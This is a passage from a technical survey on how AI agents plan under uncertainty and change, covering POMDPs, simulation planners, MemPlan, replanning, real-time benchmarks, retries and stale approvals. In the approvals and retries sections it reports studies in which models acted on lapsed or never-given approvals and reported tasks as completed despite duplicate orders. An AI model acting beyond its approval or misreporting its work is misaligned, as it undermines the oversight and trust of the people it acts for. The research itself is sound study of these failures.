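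The agent's decisions depend heavily on that model. Suppose the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, but its model still puts the accuracy at 85%. After two matching growls it opens a door, expecting to gain 6.7. The true chance that the door is safe is only 0.78, so the agent loses 14.7 on average. With a correct model, it would have waited until it had heard five more growls from one side than from the other.

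Misjudging which errors are independent does similar damage. If two nurses read the glove count from the same outdated spreadsheet, their agreement gives the agent no more evidence than one answer would. If the agent's initial belief gives a state zero probability and its model has no way of reaching that state, the probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

Designers can include some of this uncertainty in the planning problem by treating unknown features of the model as hidden parts of the state (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026, *Belief-State Engine*). The agent could then learn how reliable its hearing is while it looks for the tiger, but its belief becomes much larger. Other researchers try to learn the model from experience, as in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026). When an agent plans with a learned model, its guarantees apply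 to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate.

The result also depends on the objective being a sum of rewards. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* (Rintanen, 2012) gives a counterexample in which the goal is to keep returning to a certain state forever. The agent has two actions and cannot tell the three states apart. Alternating the actions always brings it back to the goal state, but repeating either one may not. The agent has to remember which action it took last, because the set of possible states never changes and a fixed rule based only on that set would always choose the same action.

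### Fixed plans, branching plans and replanning

When an agent knows the starting state and every action has only one possible result, a plan can be a simple list of actions. When either condition fails, there are three main ways to plan.

A *conformant plan* is also a fixed list, but it must work from every possible starting state without any observations. The clinic could place a standing order for 20 boxes of gloves a week, which is enough whatever is on the shelf, and accept the cost of the surplus. In the tiger problem, the best plan that cannot respond to growls is never to open a door.

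A *contingent plan* branches on what the agent observes. For example, the clinic's agent could ask for a recount, then order fast delivery if fewer than 10 boxes remain and look for a cheaper supplier otherwise. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two possible growls, there are about 14 million plans of four steps and more than 600 trillion of five. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) explores a compromise in which the designer caps the number of branches, with a cap of zero giving a conformant plan.

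Some contingent plans can be written compactly. To follow the best policy for the endless tiger problem, an agent only needs to count how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than the other, without computing any probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues extract such plans automatically as graphs with loops, but they note that for some endless problems, no finite graph can produce optimal behaviour.

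In *online replanning*, the agent plans from its current belief, carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) takes this approach with beliefs that are sets of possible states, without probabilities. Replanning takes much less work than planning every branch in advance, since most branches never happen. But the agent may take a step that a full plan would have ruled out, and find out only when it is too late to go back.

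### How hard exact planning is

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot see the state, even for a fixed number of steps. The problem is then as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case. If the agent can see the state, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

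Considering only policies with a short description makes the problem only somewhat easier. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, just calculating the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Kaelbling and colleagues found that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every POMDP and target value, whether some policy beats the target. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves this for total reward with and without discounting.

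With discounting, a planner can still get as close as it likes to the best value by looking far enough ahead, though the computation may be enormous and the planner cannot always determine whether the best value is just above the target or exactly on it. For example, if rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the total. Without discounting, the total from later rewards has no such bound, and this case matters most for a deployment whose distant future counts as much as its first week.

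Rintanen shows that some guarantees over endless runs are decidable. He considers plans that must keep a property true forever, or return to a goal again and again, in every possible run rather than on average. An algorithm can determine whether such a plan exists, although it may take doubly exponential time. In the worst case, this is no harder than planning to reach a goal once. The problem is decidable because the requirement applies to each run separately, whereas an average requires adding up the probabilities of infinitely many runs.

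He also warns against planning each task as if it were the last, even though this avoids the endless problem. In his example, a robot is repeatedly given the goal of collecting a valuable object. If the object lies in a hole the robot cannot escape, the robot climbs in, because its plan ignores later goals. A designer could forbid this particular hole, but listing all such traps in advance would be difficult.

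### Planning by simulation

Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, avoid most of the exact computation by sampling. Their algorithm, POMCP, stores the belief as a collection of possible states, called particles. A state that makes up 85% of the particles has a probability of about 0.85. The planner also needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. To choose one real action, it repeats these steps, often thousands of times:

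1. It picks a particle at random and treats it as the true state for one simulated run.
2. It moves down a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions and observations. At each point $h$ in the tree, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$. $V(ha)$ is the average result of $a$ so far, and $N(h)$ and $N(ha)$ count the visits to $h$ and the times the planner has tried $a$ there. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.
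3. When the run reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it and finishes the run with a simple policy, such as random actions.
4. It adds up the rewards of the run and updates the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average and receives a real observation. The planner keeps the part of the tree that matches what happened and discards the rest. The simulated states stored there become the new particles.

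With 1,000 particles in the tiger problem, about 500 would start with the tiger on the left and 500 with it on the right. If the planner simulates listening once from each particle, about 425 of the "left" particles and 75 of the "right" ones produce a growl on the left. When the agent actually hears a growl on the left, it keeps those 500 particles, of which 85% are "left". Bayes' rule gives the same result, but the planner never had to look up an observation probability.

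Silver and Veness prove that the estimated values converge to the optimal ones for any finite horizon if the belief is correct and $c$ is suitable. They tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars explorer that has to find valuable rocks. On a small map, the algorithm scored 20.7, slightly below the 21.5 of the best exact-model planner. On a map with over 7 million states, too large for the other planners, it scored 15.3, compared with 7.6 for simulation without a tree. The algorithm also played a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states. It averaged 260 points without special knowledge of the game, twice as many as simulation without a tree.

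As the history grows, the agent can run out of particles that match what it has observed, which leaves its belief empty. Silver and Veness mention this problem and add slightly altered copies of existing particles to prevent it. For the clinic, the simulator is probably the greater obstacle. It would have to produce realistic suppliers, nurses and outbreaks, and any error in it would lead to an error in the plan.

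### Language-model agents have no explicit belief

The harness of a language-model agent usually gives the model a text record of what has happened so far. *PABU* (2026) describes this as the standard design and notes that irrelevant material in the growing record raises costs and often leads to redundant actions. It instead trains the model to write a compact summary of its progress and act on that. Neither the record nor the summary is a probability distribution, though a model may well represent some uncertainty internally. The model can also act differently on two histories that should lead to the same belief, because their wording or order differs.

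An agent's written notes can make this problem worse. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy observations as established facts. If a note reads "30 boxes on Friday" and doesn't mention that the number might be a typing error, an agent that reads it in a later run has no reason to ask for a recount.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) separates two abilities that an agent needs when it is missing information. The agent must choose actions that reveal something useful, and it must update its beliefs correctly on the result, because a good question doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer.

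Chattopadhayay and Halder used ordinary software to compute the exact belief and show it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in place of the history. They compared this version with one that saw only the latest observation and another that kept a description of its beliefs in words. Each version played 40 rounds of the tiger problem. The two versions without the computed belief opened a door after the first growl in every round, which is the choice worth $-6.5$, and each found the safe door 32 times. The version with the computed belief listened 1.45 more times per round on average and found the safe door 38 times.

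This is weak evidence for a general advantage. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same set-up again for 25 rounds, the version with the computed belief succeeded in only 21 (84%). In a larger task with 64 hidden states, where the agent attacks a simulated computer network, the version with beliefs in words had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error. They had also planned to test a model that reasons step by step before acting, but could not afford to. Current reasoning models can probably do the short tiger calculation without help, but that does not show whether they can keep track of hundreds of uncertain facts over weeks of work.

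A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable substitute for an explicit belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested, at successive points in the reasoning, which action the model would take if it had to choose immediately. The preferred action typically settled about halfway through. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in the text, the preference had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone who reads the reasoning to learn what the agent will do may therefore find out well after the choice has settled.

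### MemPlan

*MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses a conventional program to plan and a language model only to translate. It works in text environments, where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. A fixed file in the planning language PDDL lists the types of objects and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. A classical planner can use such a file to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, but it also needs a complete description of the current state, which the agent does not have.

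MemPlan fills the gap with two memories. The positive memory holds facts that observations or successful actions have confirmed, such as "the pan is on the stove". The negative memory holds possibilities that a check has refuted, such as "the knife is in drawer 2". If the goal requires an object that the agent has not found, MemPlan invents a placeholder for it and lists the places where it might be. Each step then runs as follows:

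1. The language model turns the latest text into facts, and the system adds the valid ones to the positive memory.
2. The system lists the open possibilities for missing objects and removes those that the negative memory has ruled out.
3. It gives each remaining check a cost. Checks that seem relevant, given the goal and the known facts, cost 1, and less relevant ones cost more. With Song and Hoehndorf's settings, a relevance score of 0.5 or higher adds nothing, while a score of 0.2 adds 3.
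4. The planner, a program called Fast Downward, returns a whole plan, in which the costs favour the more promising checks.
5. The agent carries out only the first action, which the language model translates into a command. The system records the result and builds a new planning problem. If there is no usable action, the agent looks around instead.

In one cooking game, the recipe required grilling but the agent had not identified a grill. MemPlan planned with a placeholder named "unknown_grill_1". It could not turn the grilling action into a valid command, so it looked around, identified a barbecue as the missing device and finished the meal.

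The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as finding, cleaning and heating objects. Each method had up to 150 steps per task on 134 tasks. In ReAct, a common design, a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. LLM-DP uses a language model to guess a complete state for a classical planner, and PDDLEGO+ uses one to write and repair the planning files as it explores.

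| Method | Tasks completed | Average steps | Language-model tokens, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.9 | 0.91 million |
| ReAct with GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 10.9 | 2.74 million |
| LLM-DP | 96% | 13.2 | 0.63 million |
| PDDLEGO+ (its own detailed feedback) | 94.8% | 14.3 | 2.31 million |
| ReAct with GPT-4o | 83% | 38.2 | 5.07 million |

GPT-5.1 nearly matches MemPlan's success rate there, so MemPlan's advantage is mostly that it uses fewer steps and tokens, though LLM-DP uses even fewer tokens. The differences in success rate are larger in Robotouille, a cooking simulation with longer tasks. When each action took effect at once, MemPlan completed 71.2% of the tasks, compared with 63.6% for ReAct with GPT-5.1 and 57.9% for LLM-DP. When some effects took time, such as food cooking, MemPlan's rate fell to 41.3%, ReAct's to 24.7% and LLM-DP's to 18.5%.

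Song and Hoehndorf also tested the system with parts removed, using seven TextWorld games. The full version got a perfect score in 31 steps on average. Without the negative memory, the score fell to 0.64 and the agent repeated about 12 failed checks per game. Without placeholders, the score fell to 0.27 because the planner could not plan with objects the agent had not yet seen. When every check had the same cost, the agent still got a perfect score but needed 38 steps. The negative memory and placeholders were therefore essential to getting a perfect score, while the costs mainly saved time.

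MemPlan's memories are simpler than a belief state. Each possibility is confirmed, refuted or open, and the relevance score only affects which open possibility the agent checks first. This works if checks are reliable, but if they are right only 85% of the time, as in the tiger problem, a single wrong result could permanently rule out the true state. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge that permanent exclusion is brittle when feedback is ambiguous, and suggest lowering a possibility's priority instead.

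The planning file also has to be correct. GPT-5.1 drafted the seven files for TextWorld in advance. Five were valid at the first attempt and the other two after one round of repairs, but a valid file can still describe the environment incorrectly. A clinic would need such a file for its suppliers and staff, who do not follow fixed rules. MemPlan also starts every task with empty memories, so nobody has yet tested whether its confirmed facts stay true over weeks while other people use the shelves.

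## Planning while the world changes

MemPlan makes a new plan after every action, but it bases each plan on facts its memory holds as confirmed. If a nurse takes the last box of gloves after the agent confirms it is there, the next plan depends on a fact that is no longer true.

A plan is stale if the world has changed since the agent made it, and the change makes the rest of the plan fail or leaves it worse than some other plan. Staleness is different from uncertainty about the present state. If a nurse entered the stock count as 30 instead of 10 on Friday, the clinic agent's plan was wrong from the start, even if nobody has touched the shelf since. If the count was right but the second supplier sold out while the agent was comparing prices, a good plan became stale. Better observation before planning prevents the first problem, but even seeing the complete state doesn't prevent the second.

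A belief state can cover some of these changes, because its transition probabilities can predict how quickly the clinic uses up gloves. But in a POMDP, the environment moves one step per action, and choosing the action takes no time. A real agent may spend minutes choosing, and the world may change in ways its model leaves out.

### Monitoring, replanning and stopping early

Execution monitoring means comparing what a plan requires with what the agent observes while carrying it out. In the simplest version, the agent checks only whether the next action is possible. In a more thorough version, it checks everything the remaining steps depend on, so the clinic's agent would find out at 7 a.m. that the second supplier has sold out, rather than after the recount at eight. Neither version detects improvements, such as the first supplier restoring its two-day delivery. To detect them, the agent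 also has to look for changes that would make a different plan better.

When monitoring finds a problem, the agent can repair the affected steps or plan again from the current state. Both take time, during which the world may change again. An *anytime algorithm* helps because it has a usable answer whenever the agent stops it, and the answer tends to improve with more time. POMCP, the simulation planner from the previous section, works this way. The agent should stop planning when further improvement would add less value than the delay would remove. Suppose a plan is worth 80 dollars after one minute of computation, 95 after ten and 97 after thirty, and each minute of delay costs a dollar. The net values are 79, 85 and 67 dollars, so ten minutes is the best of the three.

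A language model that reasons at length before it names an action is not an anytime algorithm, because if the harness cuts it off early, there may be no action to carry out.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that has adopted a plan must also decide how long to stick with it. Researchers call the adopted goal or plan an *intention*, and the tendency to keep it *commitment*. An agent that constantly reconsiders its plan wastes time, but one that never does may keep pursuing a goal that has become impossible.

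Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built an adjustable simulated robot and an adjustable, changing, unpredictable world to study this trade-off. They expected the best strategy to depend on the world. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld. The agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear. Its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

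Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how committed the agent was to its plan. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before making another, a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step, and others reconsidered after a few steps.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on reconsideration that rarely altered the plan. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could overtake them by abandoning holes that had disappeared and heading for new ones. Bold agents also had the advantage when planning took a long time, since cautious agents planned at every step. Kinny and Georgeff also tried committed agents that replanned in response to particular events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. These agents avoided the worst failures of bold agents without reconsidering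 at every step. Later experiments with a more elaborate Tileworld replicated and extended the results.

A fixed level of commitment is still crude, because the same world can stay the same for a week and then change every hour. Later researchers defined an ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. No agent can follow this rule perfectly, since it would have to know the result of deliberation before starting, but it can estimate from experience whether deliberating is likely to be worth more than acting.

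### How often to replan

A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows how these quantities interact. Suppose the agent replans every $T$ hours at a cost of $c$ dollars. Important changes happen at random, on average $r$ times an hour, and following a stale plan costs $d$ dollars an hour until the next replanning. A change is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the plan stays stale for $T/2$ hours on average. If changes are rare, the total cost per hour is approximately

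$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{r d T}{2}$$

The first term falls as $T$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rd}}$$

With $c = 2$, $r = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, the agent should replan every two hours, and replanning and staleness each cost one dollar an hour. If changes become four times as frequent, the best interval halves to one hour. Small mistakes in $T$ matter little. With the original numbers, replanning every hour or every four hours raises the total cost from 2 to 2.50 dollars an hour.

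The approximation fails when several changes are likely within one interval, because a plan that is already stale cannot become stale again. In this model, a new plan stays good for $1/r$ hours on average, so it can save at most $d/r$ dollars on average. If that is less than $c$, replanning is never worthwhile. With $c = 2$ and $d = 10$, this happens above five changes an hour. At six changes an hour, the formula still gives an interval of about 15 minutes, which would cost nearly 13 dollars an hour, compared with 10 dollars an hour for never replanning.

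The formula also fails if planning takes as long as the typical gap between changes, or if the damage comes all at once, as when a supplier runs out of stock. If changes follow a timetable, the agent should replan just after each one instead of at equal intervals.

It also assumes that the agent cannot detect a change without replanning. Suppose a check costs two cents, and the agent replans only when the check finds a change. The agent should then check every 12 minutes, and the total cost falls from 2 dollars an hour to about 40 cents. This saving is the advantage of execution monitoring, provided the agent checks the right facts.

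### When memory and planning are worth the effort

*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to walk from home to food every day on a grid with barriers. The agent sees only the neighbouring cells and estimates its position by counting its own steps. In the main experiment, the grid was 15 by 15 and barriers filled 30% of it. About 10% of the barriers moved overnight, and 2% of the agent's moves went wrong, which made its position estimate drift.

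The most sophisticated agent remembered up to five days of observations and learned how reliable memories of each age were. For example, if a tenth of the barriers move every night, a barrier seen yesterday has about a 0.9 probability of still being there. The agent randomly sampled a map from these probabilities, planned a route and replanned when an unexpected barrier blocked it. If it had no usable plan, it explored the cells it had visited least that day.

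The planner needed 80 steps on average to reach the food. An agent that repeated the previous day's route, with the planner's exploration method as a fallback, needed 209. A reactive agent that could smell the direction of the food, but moved at random when it got stuck, needed 200. With complete knowledge, 15.5 steps would have been enough. When Madani and colleagues gave the reactive agent the planner's fallback, it needed only 99 steps, so part of the planner's lead over it came from better exploration.

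When moves never went wrong, the planner's advantage grew with grid size, until the original reactive agent took more than 30 times as many steps. As more moves went wrong, the advantage shrank, and eventually the reactive agent did better. A planner that is mistaken about its position maps barriers in the wrong places, while smell still points the right way.

The planner also had to plan more often when the environment changed. The median number of planning attempts per day was 1 when nothing changed and every move worked, 3 when barriers shifted, and 5.5 when moves also went wrong. Performance deteriorated when the researchers stopped memory updates after the tenth day. In another test, the food alternated between two corners. With one day of memory, the planner always looked first in the corner where the food had been the day before and needed 178 steps, slightly more than the roughly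 160 needed by the reactive agent, which had no memory. With two days of memory, the planner needed 28 steps.

Madani and colleagues conclude that memory and planning are worthwhile as long as the environment doesn't change too much and the agent isn't too uncertain about its position. The experiment favored planning, because computation carried no penalty and barriers never moved while the agent was on its way.

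### Models that reason while the clock runs

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model reasons. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 let it continue.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that advance after a fixed number of generated tokens, whether or not the model has chosen a move. One agent reasoned at length and then carried out a plan of several moves. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In Snake, it crashed into a wall because the snake had moved while the model was still reasoning about the snake's old position. A reactive agent that gave short answers responded in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

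Wen and colleagues then ran two models in parallel. One planned without interruption, while the other chose each move from the latest observation and whatever the planner had written so far. The second model could therefore use an unfinished plan, much as with an anytime algorithm. This design scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on phone tasks, such as messaging colleagues and ordering a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 web and game tasks, including live auctions and seat bookings. Both compared a clock that kept running while the model generated text with one that stopped.

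| Study | Model | Success with the clock stopped | Success with the clock running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Froger and colleagues, time-sensitive tasks | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Froger and colleagues, time-sensitive tasks | Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, high reasoning effort | 70% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 70% | 24% |
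| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 58% | 8% |

The best success rate on Realtime-Bench with the clock running was 44%, and the best model completed only 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. More reasoning did not reliably help. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 58% when the clock was stopped, but lowered it from 16% to 8% when the clock was running. Speed alone was not enough either, since a model that answered in under a second completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts.

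In one failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had closed bookings for two cancelled cruises when an update reopened bookings for one of them. The new screen showed the change, but the model moved on and left the cancelled cruise bookable. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of all failures to problems with timing, such as reasoning for too long or missing a change. The rest included misunderstood tasks and clicks that did not work, so a faster model would not prevent every failure.

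Training can reduce the problem. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the games Frogger and Snake. A version trained with the game paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under the greatest time pressure. In Snake, with a move every 50 tokens, it earned a reward of 0.02. Training without the pauses raised this to 0.55. Inserting new observations into the model's text while it was still reasoning brought it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure during training brought it to 0.85.

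Such results matter most for auctions, bookings and games. The clinic's agent rarely loses an order because of a few seconds of reasoning, and is more likely to miss changes that happen while it is inactive.

### Noticing changes between tasks

An agent that observes its environment only during tasks can miss a change until a later task fails. Dou and colleagues propose an architecture, Pera, to catch such changes earlier. Its perception component examines the results of finished tasks, the agent's stored context and procedures, and the surrounding environment. A control component then decides whether a change calls for a lifecycle task, such as updating a procedure before it is next needed.

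Suppose a supplier redesigns its order form. If one order then fails, the clinic agent cannot conclude that its ordering procedure is obsolete, because the website may have been down. Several failures, all since the redesign, are much better evidence, but an agent that treats each failure separately would miss the pattern.

No agent can watch everything, so Dou and colleagues want an agent to choose what to observe based on what it currently needs to know. They cite Guardian, an earlier patient-monitoring system that changed which data it inspected as the patient's condition changed. The clinic's agent could likewise check glove suppliers daily when stock is low and weekly when the shelf is full. Pera is a conceptual framework illustrated with a case study, so it does not establish how much such monitoring improves performance.

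### Restarts and retries

Software that runs for weeks will crash or restart at some point, and *durable execution* lets it continue afterwards. As Prakash (2026) explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the system records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the beginning but skips the completed steps and uses their recorded results to rebuild its state.

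Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the computer restarts on the second day, durable execution restores the agent's saved information, so it does not have to ask for quotes again. But durable execution cannot update that information, so the agent still has the old quote.

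According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), ordinary recovery also relies on two properties that language-model agents lack. Steps should be deterministic, so that running them again gives the same result, and idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. Without these properties, a restart can cause a second payment, as in the earlier example of the reworded request. The paper therefore recommends recording every model output and tool response so that a restarted program can reuse them.

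If the program crashes while a request is under way, the agent cannot tell from the log whether the request took effect. The supplier may have received the order even though the confirmation was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this situation in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when the agent could look up whether it had taken effect, but in 56% when the first request was still in transit and took effect later.

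Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the second problem. Suppose the clinic agent's order times out at 3:10 and the supplier's order list is empty. The order may be lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through at 3:40. Until 3:40, the agent observes the same things in either case. If it would reorder at 3:20 when the order is lost, it will also reorder when the order is queued, and the clinic will receive two deliveries. If the agent knows the longest time an order can spend in the queue, it can wait that long and check again, but without a known limit, no waiting time is safe.

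The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique code that the agent attaches to the first request and to every retry. The supplier's system carries out at most one request per code, so a late original and a retry cannot both take effect. When every service in Li's simulation accepted such keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so someone has to check the orders independently.

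An agent can avoid repeating an action without knowing whether it took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately crashed agents and replayed their actions. The full system repeated none of 200 actions, while each simpler version repeated 117. Xu then switched off the step that checks the outcome with the outside service. The system still repeated no actions, but it could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 cases where the crash came after the action took effect.

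### Approvals that arrive after the facts have changed

An approval can go out of date like any other part of a plan. Suppose the clinic's agent asks on Monday for permission to buy gloves for 400 dollars, and the manager agrees on Thursday. By then the price has risen to 650 dollars, or a nurse has found three boxes in a cupboard. The manager's decision may have been sound given Monday's facts.

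Current tools make long waits easy. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can stay open for months or longer. Its short sample program validates an expense, waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the data without checking it again. A developer who copies the sample has to add any second check. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, warn that a model resuming after several idle days with a long transcript often "remembers" approvals that nobody gave. They recommend storing the state of the approval explicitly, outside the conversation.

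Even a genuine approval may not cover what the agent does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered the action. In 5, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that safety checks usually judge an action at the time of the check and don't estimate how long the verdict will stay valid.

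Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority at the moment an action takes effect. The approval must still be in force, the facts it relied on must still hold, and it must cover exactly this action. Any earlier steps the action depends on must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the task. The service that carries out the action has to check all this and perform the action in a single operation, because otherwise something could change in between.

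At least one approval must also meet all the conditions by itself. Suppose the manager approves the gloves at 400 dollars, later approves them at 650, and then withdraws the second approval. A program that checks each condition separately could wrongly allow an order at 650 dollars, because the first approval is still in force and the withdrawn one matches the price.

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, timely notice that an approval had lapsed prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while one that checked authority published none. With the second service, the agent then used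 a separately approved test site in 11 cases, as its instructions allowed.

Refusing an action whenever anything has changed would be too strict. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, distinguish a record's version from the facts that make an action acceptable. An audit note and a failed safety test both give a record a new version, but only the failed test is a reason to stop. For the clinic's order, the relevant facts might be the price, the quantity and the delivery date. If the clinic leaves current stock off this list, the order will still pass the check after the nurse finds the three boxes.

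## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

An action is irreversible if the agent can no longer reach some earlier states after taking it. If the clinic's agent cancels the vaccine order in September and the supplier sells the batch to another clinic, the agent may have no way to get this autumn's vaccines back. Ordering too many gloves is reversible because the nurses will eventually use up the surplus.

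*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The clinic's agent can therefore restore a number in its own notes if it kept the old one. It can't reinstate a cancelled order without the supplier's consent, and if it emails a supplier the highest price the clinic would pay, deleting the email won't make the supplier forget that price. Undoing can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi replaced an edited file with a saved copy, they lost the changes someone else had made in the meantime.

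The planners in the last two sections mostly had a model of what each action does. An agent that has to learn this by acting may take an irreversible action before it knows the action is irreversible.

### Regret and traps

Researchers often measure learning by *regret*, which is the expected total reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent, when both start in the same state. Over $T$ steps,

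$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^*, a_t^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the starred states and actions belong to the reference policy, usually the best one. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. For example, regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step.

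Many algorithms learn by trying everything and keeping what works. They usually need a *communicating* environment, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. The agent can then recover from any mistake, and loses only the reward it misses on the way back. A *multichain* environment may contain states, or groups of states, that the agent can never leave. For example, if a supplier permanently closes the clinic's account after a broken promise, the agent cannot reopen it.

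*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and does not know where either leads. One leads to Heaven, where it gets high reward forever, and the other to Hell, where it gets low reward forever.

Suppose the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent takes the left-hand action with probability $p$. If Heaven is on the left, the agent's expected regret over the next $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$. If Heaven is on the right, it is $pT$. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in both cases. More computing power would not help, because the agent gets its first evidence only after making a choice it can't take back.

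Repeating one action to stay safe doesn't solve the problem either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$, but falls into a permanent trap if it ever takes $b$. In a second environment the two actions are swapped, so an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't know which action to repeat.

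If the environment reset after each episode, the agent could try one action, lose an episode at worst, and choose correctly from then on. Because it doesn't reset, the agent needs some other way to learn which action is correct.

### Why an agent in Hell can count as optimal

Some theories avoid the problem by judging an agent only on what it can still achieve. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

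$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

as $t$ grows. Here $h_{<t}$ is the agent's own history, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy *from that point on*. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average of this difference over time to go to zero, so the agent can keep making bad mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

An agent in Hell meets both conditions. The best policy from there also earns nothing, so the difference is zero.

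This measure also favours agents that fall into traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that if the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, then every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. Such an agent has to keep trying everything to be sure that it isn't missing something better. If it keeps getting opportunities that carry at least some fixed chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will. Otherwise, the opportunities must stop, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

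The theorem is about infinite time, and no deployed agent is asymptotically optimal in this sense, so it can't be used to predict what the clinic's agent will do. But simpler methods of exploration have the same weakness. Suppose an agent picks one of ten actions at random on 1% of its steps, and one of the ten is a trap. Its chance of falling into the trap is 0.1% per step, but 63% over 1,000 steps and 99% over 5,000.

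### Asking a mentor

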